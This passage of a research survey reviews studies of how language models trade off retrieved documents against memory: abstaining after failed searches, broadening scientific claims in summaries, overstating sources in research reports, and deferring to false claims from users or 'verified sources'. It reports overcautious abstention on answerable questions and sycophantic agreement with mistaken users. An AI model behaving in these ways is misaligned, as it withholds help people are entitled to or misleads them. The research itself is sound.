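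Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, usually went on to answer from memory after the tool's message. Together they answered 39% of the questions correctly without having seen any supporting passage. An instruction in the system prompt made them abstain more often, but still on only about 17% of questions.

That instruction also reduced correct answers, especially for Opus. Its abstentions rose by about 20 percentage points, while correct answers fell by about 16 and wrong answers by only 4, so most of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. For Sonnet, wrong answers fell more than correct ones, by about 6 points compared with about 3. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer wants only answers that documents support. The developer could avoid having to choose if the model reported the failed search and then separately gave an answer from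 its training.

The scoring also puts hedged and confident errors in the same "wrong" category. For example, "I found nothing, but I think it was 1987" counts the same as a confident error if the year is wrong. The high rates for Sonnet and Opus show that they seldom abstained, but they may still have hedged often.

Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to search, almost never abstained. Its training rewarded answers that matched the expected one and gave no reward for "unknown". In 72% of its wrong answers after the tool's message, its reasoning included a finding that was not in its input. The contrast with Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size, suggests that training matters more here than size.

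A real tool would also have to detect its own failures. A simple detector, set to interrupt no more than about 5% of answerable questions, identified 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. With this detector, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 26% of unanswerable questions.

### Hedges inside the documents

A medical paper may limit a finding to a certain dose, age group and period, and a summary can drop those limits. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: turning a finding about the people studied into one about people in general, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

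In one trial, the drug dulaglutide, at two stated weekly doses, was better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

The models varied widely in how often their summaries of 100 medical abstracts introduced a broader kind of conclusion than the original contained. The table gives the percentage for each model.

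| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts' summaries of 100 medical articles were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

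These figures measure how closely a summary keeps to the scope of the original, which is not quite the same as hedging. Many of the broadened claims still contained words such as "may" or "suggests". Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader conclusion, so changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as broadening even if many other trials have found the same thing. A user who asked only for a summary could still object, because the model has attributed to the authors a claim they did not make.

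Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference tuning may be partly responsible, because human raters may favour confident and widely applicable answers. This fits the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. But Peters and Chin-Yee did not compare models before and after tuning, so they could not separate its effect from that of patterns learned from scientific writing. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified generalisations for reporting science, which the human respondents disfavoured. Models may also broaden claims partly because they treat the broad versions as credible.

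### Newer models and longer reports

Newer systems still overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from long reports by seven systems that search for sources and cite them. For each one, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model compared the conclusion with all of this evidence and scored it from 1 (not overstated) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the overstatement was large enough to mislead.

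On ResearcherBench, one of the four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% by GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 3. The figure was 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The Claude models no longer stood out as the most faithful, but the tasks and measures are too different to show that they had got worse. The judge may also be too strict, since in a test sample a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the conclusions it scored 3 or more.

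Many of the missing hedges were probably in text the models never read. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the pages it didn't open, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet may include a result but leave out the paragraph that qualifies it.

Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. For Luna, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 26% with the instructions, 23% with the documents and 12% with both. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 61% to 44% with the instructions, 51% with the documents and 25% with both. The main message often stayed the same, but the models added conditions and removed words such as "proves".

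So these models can hedge when they write from documents, but they do not do so reliably by default. This fits the reweighting view better than the idea that models hedge only in chat. It also suggests that a general request such as "Avoid inaccuracies" may fail where a specific one succeeds because it does not tell the model to preserve the limits of a finding. Even a specific request cannot help if the model has not read those limits.

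### When losing a hedge is right

When a reliable document answers the question, a model should drop its hedge only if the document supports everything in its answer. If the documents conflict or are tentative, the model should keep its hedge or add one.

For short factual answers, a more useful measure than the overall rate of hedging looks only at the questions on which documents removed the model's doubt:

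$$A = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{hedge or abstention without documents, plain answer with them})$$

If a model's unhedged answers are normally right 90% of the time, an *A* of about 90% means the documents justified the added confidence. An *A* of 50% would mean the model had stopped hedging too readily. Over-refusal needs its own measure, the share of questions that the model answers correctly without documents but declines to answer with them.

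Researchers should calculate *A* separately for documents that contain the answer, documents that omit it and documents that are wrong. A low value for Setiawan's altered passages would mean something different from a low value for documents that omit the answer, where the model has no new evidence. Researchers can rule out answers from memory by asking about invented subjects. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIT-RAGBench*, writing questions about fictional companies and products and then removing the passages that contained the answers. They instructed the models to say when evidence was missing, so an answer in that condition was a clear failure to abstain.

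To test whether a model passes on the doubts in a document, researchers could write two versions of the same passage, one reporting a finding as established and the other as tentative, and ask the same question about each. A model that passes on those doubts should hedge more often with the tentative version. With search agents, researchers should also record whether the agent opened the page containing the qualification. If it didn't, improving how it reads sources matters more than training it to be cautious.

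## Whether tuned models trust documents or their own memory

Setiawan's altered passages mostly concerned facts the models had not learned, so the models had little basis for rejecting them. Even when a document contradicts a model's memory, following the document is often right, because developers use retrieval partly to supply facts that have changed since training. Researchers mostly test with false documents because they can then tell from the answer which source the model used.

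Chat tuning might make a model follow any text the user supplies, because it trains the model to follow instructions. Or it might teach the model to rely on memory, because the model practices on questions it can answer without documents.

### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed a test that later researchers adapted. They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. For example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now named Taiwan instead. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, then calculated a memorisation ratio:

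$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of cases in which the model still gives the original answer, and *p_s* is the share in which it gives the substitute. If it gives the original 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%.

Most of the tests used T5, a Google model that Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. T5 gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions and up to 75% after training on another. Larger versions relied more on memory. On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

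T5 also ignored altered passages more often when its training passages had matched the questions poorly, and very rarely when every training passage had contained the answer. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised accuracy on unaltered news questions, a kind T5 had not trained on, from 21.4% to 25.8%.

Awkward wording may explain some of the reliance on memory, since human graders found only 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. The results show that training affects how much a model relies on a passage, but they don't show the effect of chat tuning, because T5 was not a chat model.

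### How instruction tuning can weaken reliance on the text

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked three base models of about 7 billion parameters through instruction tuning. Here the term means only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, though it often covers everything that turns a base model into a chat model. At intervals, they gave the models passages about invented world events, altered biographies of real people, and instructions that contradicted famous sayings, such as to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

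Reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell. On the invented events, Llama-2-7B followed the passage 40% of the time before tuning, almost 90% early in tuning, and then gradually less often. Across the conflict tests, the rate rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, which was still no lower than the base model's. Scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading test, kept improving long after the decline began.

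Goyal and colleagues found that the model's reliance on the test passages still fell during tuning when they removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested it on altered capitals. This ruled out the explanation that the model had memorised facts during tuning that contradicted the passages. Reliance also fell when they trained only on examples that came with a text to read, so a shortage of such examples was not the cause either.

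The cause was training examples whose text repeats what the model already knows. If an example states that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument Emmy played, the model has to read the text, but if the same example is about Einstein, it can answer from memory.

To explain the rise and fall, Goyal and colleagues analysed a simplified model with one layer. In this model, attention sets how much the supplied text and the subject of the question each contribute to the answer. Leaving out some terms, training shifts attention towards the text in proportion to

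$$(1-p)\,(v_c - v_s)$$

where *p* is the probability the model already gives to the correct answer, and *v_c* and *v_s* are how strongly the text and the subject point to that answer. For Emmy, only the text helps, so the shift is towards the text. For Einstein, the subject points to "violin" more strongly than the text does, so the shift is away from the text.

Suppose that *v_c* − *v_s* is 3 for Emmy and −1 for Einstein. Early in training, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% for Emmy and 80% for Einstein. Emmy's example contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the shift in attention and Einstein's contributes 0.2 × −1 = −0.2, so attention moves towards the text. Once the model has learned to use the text about Emmy and gives the correct answer a probability of 98%, her example contributes only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. Einstein's still contributes about −0.2, so attention moves back towards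 the subject. This makes the model more likely to answer from memory when a later prompt contradicts that memory.

A further experiment supports this account. When Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of the training examples whose answers the model could predict best without the text, the model's reliance on the text barely fell during training. However, the mathematical proof covers only the one-layer model, and they make no causal claim about attention in full-sized models.

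Adding altered passages to the training data helped Llama-2-7B less than it had helped T5. It made the model more likely to follow altered biographies but had no effect on how it handled the famous sayings. With one training set, it also reduced accuracy on the ordinary reading test from 76% to 62%, perhaps because the model had learned to avoid answers that agreed with its memory.

### Training with documents, and the chat format

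Training that requires a model to use documents increases its reliance on them, which can make it less accurate when they are wrong or missing. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained with supplied text relied more on that text and less on knowledge stored in their parameters. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with more context made them more accurate when the test documents supported the correct answer, but generally less accurate when the documents were missing or contradicted it.

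Such training can also weaken other parts of chat behaviour. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on a given text made it more faithful to that text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop.

A tuned model may also use a document less because it fails to find the relevant part. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most made more errors than their base versions. Removing the chat template, the markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, reduced these errors. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

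The tuned models could therefore still retrieve the sentence, but the chat format partly suppressed this ability. With the template in place, the models put less attention on the user's text. Artificially increasing that attention raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's score to 93.8%, though it slightly lowered the score on a task that required arithmetic as well as reading.

Wang and colleagues suggest a cause similar to the one Goyal and colleagues found. By one measure, only 10 to 23% of the instructions in three popular training sets depended strongly on the user's text. But in the test, the model retrieves a hidden sentence that doesn't conflict with its memory, so it measures attention to the text, not whether the model would rely on it over its memory.

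### One false sentence or a false passage

Pandere and colleagues did test such conflicts. Before examining the internals of their three pairs of small models, they measured how often the base and tuned versions accepted false facts. They presented each fact in two ways. The bare version stated the fact in a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", then repeated the beginning of that sentence for the model to complete. The passage version added invented details, such as the NBA having drafted Messi.

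The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in per cent.

| Model | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning greatly reduced how often the models accepted a bare false sentence, but it had much less effect when the falsehood came in a passage. Pandere and colleagues describe the tuned models as more sceptical of unsupported contradictions but still easy to persuade with a well-written falsehood.

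Scepticism may not fully explain the first result. A base model continues text, so when a prompt contains a sentence followed by the start of the same sentence, the model would naturally repeat the ending. Some of the base models' high rates may reflect copying more than trust. The tuned models also received the prompts without a chat template. If the template reduces attention to the user's text, as Wang and colleagues found, tuned models might accept bare sentences even less often in an actual chat.

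The passages were longer than the bare sentences, claimed to offer evidence, repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with a question. Any of these differences could have made them more persuasive. The updating view can explain the result if the passages seemed better supported. For bare sentences, the results don't fit the chat-bound prediction that a tuned model will be about as credulous as its base version. The results are less informative about passages, because the base models already accepted almost all of them, so tuning could hardly raise the rate.

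Other experiments found similarly high rates for fluent text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. In its own tests with a single source, four of five models did so at least 94% of the time. It also cites evidence that adding an unrelated passage made models disregard an answer they knew in over 60% of cases. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that unhelpful passages made Qwen decline questions it could answer.

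### The same attention heads at different strengths

To see what tuning had changed, Pandere and colleagues examined the models' attention heads. For each head, they estimated how much a small change in its output would alter

$$L = \text{logit}_{\text{context}} - \text{logit}_{\text{memory}}$$

where a logit is the score the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities. A head that strongly affects *L* helps to decide whether the model answers "basketball" or "football".

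They then compared the ten most influential heads in each base model, *A*, with the ten in its tuned version, *B*, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Llama's two lists shared eight heads and contained twelve different heads between them, for an overlap index of 8/12, or 0.67. Qwen's two lists shared nine heads, as did Gemma's, for an index of 0.82 each. Two random lists would rarely score above 0.05. Before the analysis, the researchers had decided to count a score above 0.6 as high overlap and one below 0.3 as evidence of rewiring.

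Overlap shows only that the same heads remained influential. To test whether these heads caused the behaviour, the researchers disabled them by replacing each head's output with its average, a form of ablation. Disabling the five main heads that favour the prompt lowered the rate of following the bare sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones. Disabling five random heads from the same layers changed it by at most 3 points on average.

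The tuned models followed the sentence less often even before the heads were disabled, so relative change is the better comparison. Disabling the heads removed about 95% of Gemma's reliance on the sentence before tuning and 92% after it. The figures were 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 46% and 38% for Llama. The heads were about as important to the remaining reliance after tuning as before, so "reweighted" describes the change better than "rebuilt".

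Tuning changed the connections between heads more than the heads themselves. The overlap among the 50 most important connections was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. These tests also don't show where tuning made the difference, because earlier layers could be sending the same heads different information.

The tuned models were finished releases whose developers had used both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning. It supports the reweighting view of chat tuning as a whole, but only in small models and on simple facts.

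### How the user phrases a false claim

A broader comparison gave a similar result, with one clear exception. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways and tested 16 base and tuned models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. They asked each model whether the false answer was right and whether the true one was, and counted it as following the prompt only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

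Most base models followed the prompt at least as often as their tuned versions, but the tuned Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1% more than its base model, so tuning does not always reduce reliance on the prompt. Larger Llama and Gemma models generally followed the prompt less than smaller ones in the same family, and Llama models followed it less than other models of similar size.

Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average, as were formal language, a tone suited to a child, emotional appeals and appeals to authority. Questions, weak claims with words such as "might", and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive. In several models, the gap between base and tuned versions was largest for claims that expressed strong or weak certainty.

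Averaging over these phrasings mixes different kinds of behaviour. A user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" may want the model to accept the premise, but "My brother believes" gives it little reason to. Du, Wastl and colleagues also tested each model only on facts it had already learned, so the test facts may have differed between a base model and its tuned version.

They attribute the lower rates to instruction tuning, which they say rewards models for attending to instructions in the prompt. It is hard to see why that would make a model less likely to follow a command to remember something. Goyal and colleagues' account fits better because it explains how tuning could strengthen reliance on memory.

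### Better answers with less use of the evidence

Real documents rarely repeat one false fact several times in a few lines. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited research papers, changing one fact that determined the answer to a question and any text that depended on it. A model that used the evidence should change its answer. If a model answered correctly from the original paper and gave the same answer after the change, they called this evidence bypass.

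Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B, starting from its base version. One was on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes an answer and is trained, at each token, to match the probabilities a larger model gives to possible next tokens. The main runs used the same questions, number of training steps and amount of supervised text. The last row of the table is a variant they designed to reduce bypass. All figures are percentages.

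| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, altered paper | Evidence bypass | Abstains when the evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 |
| The larger model's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 |
| Distillation with paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 19.1 |

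Every form of training in the table improved accuracy on the original papers and reduced it on the altered ones. Standard distillation produced both the largest gain and the largest drop, so a developer who tested only with the original papers would have chosen the model that responded least to the evidence. Bypass rates are calculated on the questions each model first answered correctly, so they do not cover exactly the same questions for every model, but the fall in accuracy on altered papers supports the same conclusion.

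Distillation increased bypass most where the base model had already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. The increase was about 5 percentage points where that preference was weakest and 20 where it was strongest. This is similar to the Einstein problem. In ordinary training data, the paper and the model's initial guess often agree, so a model can do well without reading carefully.

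The paired version addressed this by training on two versions of a paper that supported different answers to the same question. It kept most of the gain on original papers and recovered about two-thirds of the loss on altered ones. Another variant marked the words in the paper that contained the answer, but only for the larger model. Bypass then fell to 14.8%, below the base model's rate. Distillation therefore does not have to weaken the use of evidence, though it did when the training did too little to make the small model depend on the document.

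These results also suggest that the high rates for short passages may not hold for full papers. Pandere and colleagues' tuned models followed at least 88% of the false passages, but the distilled model here kept its original answer in over a third of the cases where the paper no longer supported it. The models and questions differ, but a changed fact is much easier to overlook in a full paper than in a short passage that repeats it.

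### Opinions that change after reading

Documents can also affect a model's answers to questions with no agreed factual answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 political survey questions before and after they read conservative or progressive texts of up to 80,000 words. No one tried to persuade the models. In another condition, the models themselves searched for material on the same topics. The researchers also gave them tasks in which the choice of action implied a political position.

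The table shows the percentage of opinions and actions that changed.

| Model | Opinions, reading | Opinions, own research | Actions, reading | Actions, own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
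| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Reading changed the models' stated opinions more than research did, possibly because the research agents mostly collected short excerpts and summaries. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger changes, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. Actions also changed, though not always as much as opinions did. After GPT-5 did its own research, 1.7% of its opinions and 9.9% of its actions changed.

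These figures count changes in both directions, including any that would have happened if the researchers had just repeated the question. The net shifts were smaller. GPT-5's answers became 7.2 percentage points more conservative after it read conservative material and 1.4 points more progressive after it read progressive material. For Claude 4 Sonnet, both shifts were 4.5 points. The models' initial answers were mostly progressive, which left more room to move toward conservative ones.

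Geng and colleagues also tested whether the sentences most relevant to a question caused the change. Removing up to 200 of them had no consistent effect, and they conclude that the broader framing of the text mattered more than specific information. But their results for Grok 4 suggest that specific information could still explain most of the effect. With the conservative texts in this smaller test, 90% of its answers changed after it read the full text, and 76.7% changed after it read only the ten most relevant sentences. Removing 200 sentences may not have removed a long book's main arguments, because the book probably repeats them many times.

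It is harder to judge whether these changes were justified than when a model accepts a false fact, because a good argument may be a reason to change a political opinion. But a user who asks for a model's view may not expect it to depend on which book the model read last. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether chat tuning made opinions more or less stable.

Factual text can have broader effects when the prompt presents it as the model's own answers. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. This is weak evidence about ordinary retrieved documents, because the question-and-answer format prompts the model to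 continue in a role.

### Separating preference tuning from the other stages

Most comparisons between a base model and its chat version measure the combined effect of several training stages. With *C* for the rate at which a model follows a conflicting document, the total change is

$$C_{\text{final}} - C_{\text{base}} = (C_{\text{SFT}} - C_{\text{base}}) + (C_{\text{final}} - C_{\text{SFT}})$$

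where SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final model has also had preference tuning. Pandere and colleagues measured only the total. Goyal and colleagues studied the first difference and found that it depends heavily on when fine-tuning stops. The second difference would show what preference tuning adds, provided that no other training takes place in between.

OLMo 3 would suit this test because Blank and colleagues have already compared its sycophancy before and after DPO. Researchers could give the same two versions, and the base model, a set of false documents to test the updating view's prediction that DPO increased deference to documents as well as to users.

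The test should include only facts that all three versions know, and each prompt should appear with and without the chat template. It should also separate the features combined in Pandere and colleagues' passages, for example by comparing a bare sentence, the same sentence repeated four times and a passage that states the claim only once. Automatic matching would be safer than a model judge for scoring the answers. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdicts on conflicts between a document and memory. It also found that these conflicts do little harm on tasks that require little knowledge, so the test should include tasks that depend on memory to different degrees.

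Even then, a change after DPO might come from further exposure to the chosen answers rather than from the comparison with rejected ones. To check this, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the SFT model on the chosen answers alone and train another with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, as Blank and colleagues did. They could then repeat the experiment with preference pairs that include documents. Whether preference tuning moves a model toward documents or toward its own memory depends on which answers it rewards. Context-DPO, for example, specifically rewards answers that follow the supplied text.

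## Whether deference to sources and to users is one trait

On the updating view, a model that yields more to its users should also yield more to its sources, and an intervention that reduces one kind of deference should reduce the other. Two papers from autumn 2026 reach seemingly conflicting conclusions about this prediction. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, argue that the two kinds of deference differ enough to need separate tests and separate fixes. Shapira and colleagues argue that deference to users is one case of a general process, so reducing it risks making a model ignore good sources.

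### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra gave eight models two-option trivia questions, first without a hint and then with a note before the question that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. In another version, the user named the same wrong option after the question, claiming to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure".

The table shows how often the source's note changed an answer the model got right without it. The last column compares how much the two claims raised the overall rate of wrong answers.

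| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source's note | Effect of the user's claim, as a share of the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | About the same |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

The user's claim had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, so a developer who tested only whether they agreed with mistaken users would have missed their deference to sources. These results also count against the prediction that models that defer more to users also defer more to sources.

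Some of the flipped answers may have been guesses. Without a note, OLMo-3.1 chose the wrong one of the two options 53% of the time, which is close to chance, so many of its correct answers were probably low-confidence. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how consistent the answers were, then suggested a new, wrong option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the new option in 7% of cases when its sampled answers had all agreed and in 77% when they had not. Uncertainty could therefore explain some of the differences between models in the table, but it cannot explain why the source had more effect than the user on the same questions.

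### Removing a direction from the activations

Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the open models to see whether the two claims work through the same mechanism. As Maskey and colleagues did for over-refusal, they took the difference between two average activations at one layer, here for prompts with and without the source's note. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the source direction, *v*. Prompts with the user's claim gave a user direction in the same way. To remove a direction from an activation *h*, they computed

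$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

The product *h · v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and α sets how much of that part to remove. For example, if *h* were (3, 4) and *v* were (1, 0), removal with α = 1 would turn *h* into (0, 4), changing only the part along *v*.

The table shows how many percentage points each removal added to or took from the rate at which a model followed the wrong answer.

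| Model | Direction removed | Source's wrong answer | User's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| OLMo-2 | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source or user direction mainly affected agreement with the claim that direction was fitted to. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. As a control, Kumar and Chopra also removed a direction that distinguishes a model's usual assistant persona from role-play. This changed agreement rates by less than 3 points in these three models, but it lowered OLMo-2's agreement with the source by 70 points,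 as much as removing the source direction did. They therefore exclude OLMo-2 from their causal claim.

The source and user directions are nearly parallel. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.914 in Qwen3.5 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS. Removing one of two directions with cosine similarity *c* leaves a fraction √(1 − *c*²) of the other, or about 41% in Qwen3.5 and 10% in GPT-OSS. Removing GPT-OSS's user direction therefore also removes about 90% of its source direction, so it is puzzling that the model still followed the source almost as often as before. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part represents someone's endorsement of an answer, while the small remainder represents what is specific to the speaker. They present this as an interpretation because they did not isolate the shared part.

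The two directions could also have differed because of wording and position, since the source's note came before the question and the user's claim came after it. To address this, Kumar and Chopra ran a second intervention. They took the difference between the average activations for source and user claims, subtracted the part the two had in common, and added the result to the activations for the words of the claim. With matched wording and position, shifting a source's claim towards the user in this way closed 55 to 61% of the gap between the two, and shifting a user's claim towards the source made the models follow it more.

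However, the matched prompts described one speaker as "a verified expert source" and the other only as "the user", so the intervention may also have changed how reliable the speaker seemed. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that it may change more than the speaker's identity.

### Retrieved documents, and the models that do not fit

These tests used a bare note, so Kumar and Chopra also put the false claim in a block presented as a retrieved document, reusing the directions fitted on notes. The table gives the rate of wrong answers before removal, in per cent, and the changes in percentage points.

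| Model | Note, before removal | Document, before removal | Document, source direction removed | Document, user direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 84.9 | 41.0 | −31.2 | −4.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 98.4 | 70.3 | −27.9 | −4.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 89.1 | 56.5 | −22.5 | −4.3 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 82.7 | 64.0 | −29.8 | −4.4 |

The claim was less persuasive in a document than in a note, but the difference between the two removals remained. The finding therefore extends to text formatted like a retrieved document, but not to retrieval itself, because no search engine was involved and the "document" did little more than credit an answer to a verified source. The figures also come from whichever tested layer gave the largest reduction.

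Gemma-4 followed sources readily, but none of the directions controlled its behaviour. Adding one direction to prompts without a note flipped 10.6% of correct answers in the first run and 1.7% when Kumar and Chopra repeated it. The direction seems to encode the presence of an endorsement but not to determine whether the model follows it. Causal evidence therefore supports separating deference to sources from deference to users in three of the five open models.

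Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both claims, although the scoring program could not parse almost a quarter of its answers. The model may not show the same resistance when it works as an agent. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Gemini models fairly often rejected corrupted results from a tool that runs code, but frequently adopted corrupted results from search. In one comparison, agents gave up 33 to 40% of the answers they had got right without the tool.

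One of Kumar and Chopra's experiments suggests that deference to sources and deference to users share a mechanism. They fitted a general "authority" direction to correct and incorrect source notes together, then added it while a user pressed a false assumption over five turns. The share of conversations in which the model gave in rose from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. So a direction learned only from sources made these models yield more to users. The 91% figure may be inflated, because the altered model fell into repetitive loops in the published example, and the judge counted any failure to correct the user as giving in.

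### False claims from users and from others

Shapira and colleagues began with two frontier models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two from Anthropic, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice academic questions. For each question, they used another model to find the most plausible wrong option and added a sentence endorsing it. They attributed the sentence to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

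Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than users did, as Kumar and Chopra also found in most of their models. When the user and a source backed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually switched to the option backed by the more credible source. Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance, so the claim's content does not explain all of the user's influence. A result from the lookup tool was especially persuasive, and in most models it was nearly as persuasive when the user reported it.

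To test whether approval matters, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would read their answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. The models had understood the instruction, since they answered questions about it correctly and used it in a separate task where points depended on who received the message.

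This counts against deliberate approval-seeking within a conversation. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour comes from, because training on human approval could produce a habit of agreement that persists when nobody is there to approve. Both versions of the prompt also said that only factual correctness affected the score, which may have reduced any attempt to please even in the visible condition.

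### Models and prompts that reduce both kinds of deference

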